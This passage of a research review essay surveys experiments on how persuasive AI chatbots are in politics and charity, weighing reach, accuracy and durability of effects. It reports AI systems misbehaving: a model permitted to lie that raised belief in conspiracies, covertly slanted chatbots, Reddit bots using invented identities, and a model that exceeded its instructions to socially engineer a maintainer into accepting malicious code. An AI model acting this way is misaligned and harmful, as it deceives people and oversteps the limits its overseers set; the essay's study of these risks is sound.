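However, besides changing the number of claims, the limit made the messages shorter and the waits longer, and participants rated the slowed-down AI as 7.5 points more human. If it seemed more like a person, people may have resisted it more, whatever facts it offered. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone talked to a language model but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine, though the topics were light, such as the best time of day to exercise. The longer waits in the slowed-down condition also gave people more time to think of objections.

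Researchers would have to vary length, speed and the number of claims independently to separate these possibilities. Even then, they would need to explain why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a long list might be more likely to contain the one argument a particular person cares about, or a long list might look like a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

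The rules of the contest may also have slowed the humans. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could bring in AI-written text, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with a stock of prepared paragraphs might keep up better than the debaters did. People may also listen more to someone they know and trust than to a stranger, but none of these experiments tested this.

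### Could people tell what was true?

If the number of claims matters so much, it also matters whether people notice false ones. Participants in the expert study seem to have been almost unable to notice them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot, and about as closely with changes of opinion. The researchers didn't randomly assign how accurate each persuader was, and an automated fact-checker makes mistakes that would weaken any correlation. But if participants had been good at spotting falsehoods, the correlation should still have been well above 0.05.

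Experiments that did control whether an AI misled people support the same conclusion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model argued either for or against the theory and was allowed to lie. It could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative than the one that debunked it. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. However, there may be few true facts that support a conspiracy theory, whereas a chatbot can argue for most ordinary policies without inventing anything.

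### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment in the expert study again measured a real action, this time donating to charity. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and recruited 18 of its canvassers. Participants talked to a canvasser, to Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, to an AI about something unrelated. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

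Because of the petition results, the team told Claude to explain what an individual donation achieves in practice instead of using the ordinary information strategy. Claude raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. The estimate for the canvassers is so imprecise (1.5 to 11.6 points) that the ratio between the two effects means little. The estimated difference of 14.7 points is more precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

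It isn't clear why the AI did so much better. The experiment didn't include a slowed-down AI, so it doesn't show whether speed and volume matter as much for donations as for opinions. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on everything the team asked about, including its arguments and empathy, but that may only be because people rate a partner more highly after being convinced.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts that AI reliably beat the professionals in these experiments but calls the set-ups "quite contrived". Linch also doubts that we can learn much about real donations from gifts of a fraction of a pound. That seems fair, since most people can give away 20p of a bonus they have just received without thinking hard, while a fundraiser usually wants a monthly payment. Canvassers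 also don't usually work by typing to strangers.

### What remained months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people rated the same positions again, between five and ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

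Most of the effect disappears within a year, though well over a third of it lasted a month in the conversation study. The two figures come from different models and issues, and no one has yet followed the same people at both points.

The follow-up also helps to answer the objection that participants may just give the answers they think the researchers want, known as an experimenter demand effect. This objection applies to the conversation study too. A control group does not remove the effect, because people who chatted about something else get no hint of which answers the researchers want.

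Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a wish to please researchers could hardly produce effects that last for months. This is convincing for the part that lasted, since a person who gave a polite answer in November has little reason to remember or repeat it the following September. But only 1.9 of the 12.9 points lasted. The other 11 could be real changes of opinion that faded, or they could be partly politeness, and the follow-up cannot separate the two.

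Other research makes it unlikely that politeness accounts for most of them. In *Demand effects in survey experiments* (2019), Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated five experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. This made little difference to the results. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson reviewed the evidence and concluded that the potential impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it. But being told a hypothesis is different from spending 14 minutes with a persistent persuader, so some doubt remains about the exact size of the effects.

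The objection that participants may have raised their ratings to help the researchers applies less to AI's lead over humans than to the effect of either one alone. Participants in both groups had a partner with the same aim, so a wish to help should have raised both sets of ratings. The petition experiments also offer some reassurance. Giving a campaign group a name and email address is a bigger step to take out of politeness than moving a rating up a few points. And if people had mainly been trying to please, the strategy that raised their stated support most would probably not have come last for signatures.

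## From experiments to real politics: reach, risks and benefits

All participants in these experiments had agreed, usually for money, to give their attention to a chatbot, a person or a text. A real campaign has to get people's attention before it can persuade them, and Tappin thinks getting it is the harder part. He argues this in two pieces he wrote alone, a preprint from December 2025 and a blog essay from mid-2026.

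### Reach against persuasiveness

A message's effect on public opinion depends on how much it persuades each person who sees it and how many people see it. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin writes that most studies measure only persuasiveness. He argues that exposure varies far more. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An average message with a huge audience therefore generally shifts public opinion more than a very persuasive message with an ordinary audience.

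An invented example shows the arithmetic for a country of ten million adults.

| | People reached | Effect on each (points) | People × points | Average shift across the country (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.10 |
| Chatbot conversation | 20,000 | 10 | 200,000 | 0.02 |

The advertisement has five times the total effect of the conversations, although its effect on each viewer is only a tenth as large. The campaign would need 100,000 conversations to match it.

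Tappin's earlier results fit the claim about persuasiveness. In the archive of Democratic campaign advertisements, an ad was often 50% more persuasive than average. Targeting was about 70% more persuasive than the best single message, and conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a static message. These gains are worthwhile but small compared with a hundredfold difference in audience size.

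The argument is about how content differs in general, so it doesn't settle where a campaign should spend its next pound. For a campaign that can't easily enlarge its audience, a message that is 50% more persuasive is worth as much as an audience 50% larger, and may cost less. Exposure counts can also mislead, because a survey participant usually watches an advertisement to the end, whereas many of the million people "reached" online will have scrolled past it. The argument is also about mass persuasion, so it doesn't cover someone who needs to persuade only one official to hand over a password.

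### What the chatbot replaces

In his later essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that a chatbot's effect depends on what the person would have done otherwise, which researchers call the counterfactual. He illustrates this with an experiment on loneliness, in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, and the other two activities did not reduce it. So the chatbot was beneficial compared with YouTube but made no difference compared with the stranger.

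A chatbot's measured effect depends on what it is compared with, which in politics might be an advertisement, an email, a canvasser or nothing at all. Tappin writes that recent chatbots have consistently large effects compared with nothing and smaller ones compared with a written message. He considers the evidence mixed on whether they are more persuasive than video advertisements. In the conversation study, GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points compared with no persuasion but by only 2.9 points compared with its own static message.

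Tappin then considers exposure, or how many people a message reaches. Participants in the studies typically have a political conversation lasting five to ten minutes, and he suspects that far fewer people would agree to that than would watch a short video advertisement. In the invented example above, a campaign that dropped its advertisement to pay for the chatbot would lose four-fifths of its total effect, even though the chatbot is ten times as persuasive per person.

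Tappin also compares the quality of chatbots' persuasion with that of the political advertisements they might replace. He argues that a chatbot that wins votes with accurate information and reasonable arguments is not obviously harmful, and that political advertisements are full of spin and selective evidence. He does not think this excuses inaccurate chatbots, which should do better than the average advertisement. But the essay includes no measurement of how accurate advertisements are, so whether replacing them with chatbots would leave voters better or worse informed remains a matter of judgement.

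The European Union's AI Act has a version of this problem. It prohibits AI systems from using manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead people to a decision "they would not have otherwise taken" and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover. As far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" refers to. A court could compare the chatbot with no AI, a different version of the same AI, or whatever else the person might have read, and its verdict could depend on which comparison it chose.

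Tappin's argument is logically sound, but, as he acknowledges, it depends on what people give up when they use a chatbot, and hardly anyone has collected data on that. He suggests borrowing methods from social media research, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people temporarily stop using a service. He also notes that the alternatives may change as AI spreads, since the friends people would have called may be talking to chatbots too.

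### A field experiment on covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group had a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. Another had an unmodified chatbot. The third had the unmodified chatbot, followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

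Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were of similar size, the standard error of the difference between any two would be about 0.04 standard deviations before adjusting for people's initial views, so the true covert effect could well be zero. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

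This is the best support so far for Tappin's view that attention is the bottleneck. People changed their minds when they sat through an argument, but barely did when the subject had to come up on its own. However, the main result does not show whether the policy rarely came up, which would be a problem of exposure, or came up often but the covert arguments were weak.

Testing only one policy and one chatbot also leaves many situations unexamined. Few people are likely to discuss an economic policy while planning a holiday, but many might ask about a candidate in the week before an election. A chatbot could also raise politics unprompted or slant its answers on many subjects.

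Tappin's own arithmetic is also a reason not to dismiss small effects on very large audiences. If the 1-point shift is real and a company produces it among 50 million users, a net 500,000 people would change sides on the question. Open conversations with a 21-point effect would need about 2.4 million willing participants to produce the same net change.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

The cost of persuading one voter combines reach and persuasiveness in a single measure. Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated this cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which included experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, they estimated that a chatbot cost between $48 and $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared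 with $100 for traditional campaign methods.

At those prices, $1 million would persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 people instead of 10,000. The saving is real but wouldn't transform an election by itself. It also depends on how many people agree to talk. If most of the money goes on finding willing participants, halving the share who accept would nearly double the cost per voter and eliminate the saving. Newer and more persuasive models would lower the cost.

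Campaigns have begun to find out how many voters will talk to a chatbot. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how several campaigns used chatbots to text voters before the US midterm elections in November 2026. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, using material the campaign has approved. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) reports that in one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies, and 170 to 340 of those voters would stay engaged for at least an hour. Even if everyone who replied moved by 10 points, the average shift across all the targeted voters would be only 0.17 points. An advertisement with a 1-point effect would match that if 17% of the same voters watched it.

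### The risks

Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors warn that powerful organisations with privileged access to post-training could gain a large advantage in shaping opinion and so concentrate their power further, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025). They base this on the conversation study, in which training for persuasion made some chatbots up to 51% more persuasive, while personal data about users added little. An organisation would therefore gain more from knowing how to train a persuasive model than from collecting data on voters. The warning is less certain for the strongest models, because the reward model helped the commercial ones much less.

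The companies that build the leading models are the clearest example of such an organisation. They control post-training and can decide what their models will and won't argue for. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests that a routine update could make a product used by millions noticeably more persuasive without anyone outside the company knowing. Governments could use the same power. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a review of AI's effects on online information, identifies state control over AI development as one of the main political dangers, because a regime could build its preferred narratives into the technology.

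Tappin's objection about reach is also weakest for companies and governments, because people already bring questions to their chatbots. Kalla's result is reassuring about a covert campaign on one policy, but less so about a slant across all of a model's answers over several years, which no experiment has tested.

A reward model made a small Llama model as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which suggests that groups with few resources could build persuasive systems outside developers' safeguards. The co-authors also warn that some of these groups might use such systems to promote extremist ideologies or stir up unrest in a rival country. A company that makes its own chatbot refuse to write propaganda still can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

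The small model relied on GPT-4o to choose its replies, which weakens this warning. Tappin's argument about exposure also applies fully to these groups, since an extremist organisation with an excellent chatbot still has to find people who will talk to it.

The third warning concerns the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, which a University of Oxford press release (2025) describes as a serious challenge for public trust. The main evidence is that accuracy fell with the information prompt and that participants in the expert study failed to notice false claims. Developers can sometimes avoid the trade-off, though, since imitation training raised accuracy without reducing persuasiveness.

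The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists several dangers that do not depend on a mass audience. State-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies, and extremists have used it to expand recruitment. In summer 2026, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions and used social engineering on the maintainer of an open-source project to get them to accept malicious code. Tappin's argument about elections does little to reduce these concerns, since persuading one person may be enough.

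### The possible benefits

AI can help small charities and outsider candidates as well as fringe groups. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign used chatbots to text voters as another way of making people feel heard. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that some of AI's largest political effects will come from letting less capable organisations produce and monitor more. The petition experiments suggest that a chatbot could also help such groups get supporters to sign petitions, if the groups can get those supporters to start a conversation.

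Citizens may also become better informed. In two experiments Tappin cites, on US crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, and did about as well as people who searched the internet. A later UK study found the same pattern with newer chatbots and more topics. Results are mixed when chatbots are compared with material written by scientific experts, and in some cases people learned less from the chatbot.

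The chatbots in that research were answering questions, not trying to persuade, so the results do not contradict the loss of accuracy in the conversation study. The results suggest that a chatbot's instructions matter a great deal. After its own work on political information, AISI concluded that fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated", but added that chatbots' persuasive abilities are improving and that its participants came from one country during a single election.

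Persuasion can also correct mistaken beliefs. In a 2024 experiment that Linch describes, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Simon suggests that public bodies might use chatbots to help people quit smoking, though these bodies would have the same difficulty as a campaign in getting people to take part.

### Do the experiments overstate or understate the danger?

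Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks experiments overstate AI's persuasive power in real politics. He accepts that AI can persuade but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, since getting attention is harder and changing settled views is harder still. Karthik Tadepalli goes further and argues that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world at all. His main evidence is the midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If these had worked, he argues, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also points to covert foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report reached a significant real audience.

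The midterm evidence is weaker than it looks. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a half-point effect in the other direction. The failure of an advertisement made with AI is also weak evidence about conversation, which is what the recent experiments tested. The low reply rate to campaign texts is better evidence because it directly measures the bottleneck, which is getting people to respond.

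The experiments may also understate the danger. Most measure a single conversation, while many people use the same chatbot every day. Most also measure opinions rather than actions, although the petition experiments found that a chatbot can get existing supporters to act, which may matter more in an election than converting opponents. And researchers work under ethical limits that a propagandist would ignore.

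Linch gives an example of that last point. GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers on a test where contractors rated written arguments. When researchers from Zurich secretly used it on a Reddit forum for people who want their opinions challenged, its accounts reached the 98th percentile at changing minds. The accounts also used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The two percentiles measure different things, and users of that forum have already offered their attention, so the comparison does not overcome Tappin's objection. But it does suggest that somebody could build a more persuasive chatbot than a well-behaved one in a survey.

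Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, is more concerned about future systems that can build long relationships, manipulate insiders or lead political movements. Linch's estimate for current AI is close to the sceptics', placing its real-world persuasiveness somewhere between that of an ordinary person and a typical professional. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly models will improve and whether people will come to rely on them for advice, rather than about what the existing experiments found. People are protected now by how little attention they give to AI persuasion, and that protection will weaken if they start routinely asking chatbots about politics.

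Tappin is closer to the sceptics on elections. In the 2026 essay, he calls concern about campaigns using chatbots for mass political persuasion "rather overblown", and he discloses that he co-authored some of the research he discusses. He allows that current or future models might consistently outperform advertisements and trained human persuaders, but wrote that he was still waiting for reliable evidence. The expert study, which he co-authored, has provided some for typed conversations. The joint *Science* paper warns about concentrated power and extremist groups, whereas his essay emphasises attention and what chatbots replace. In a comment LSE published when the *Science* paper came out, he was more neutral, saying policymakers and the public should be "clear-eyed about both its potential and its limitations".
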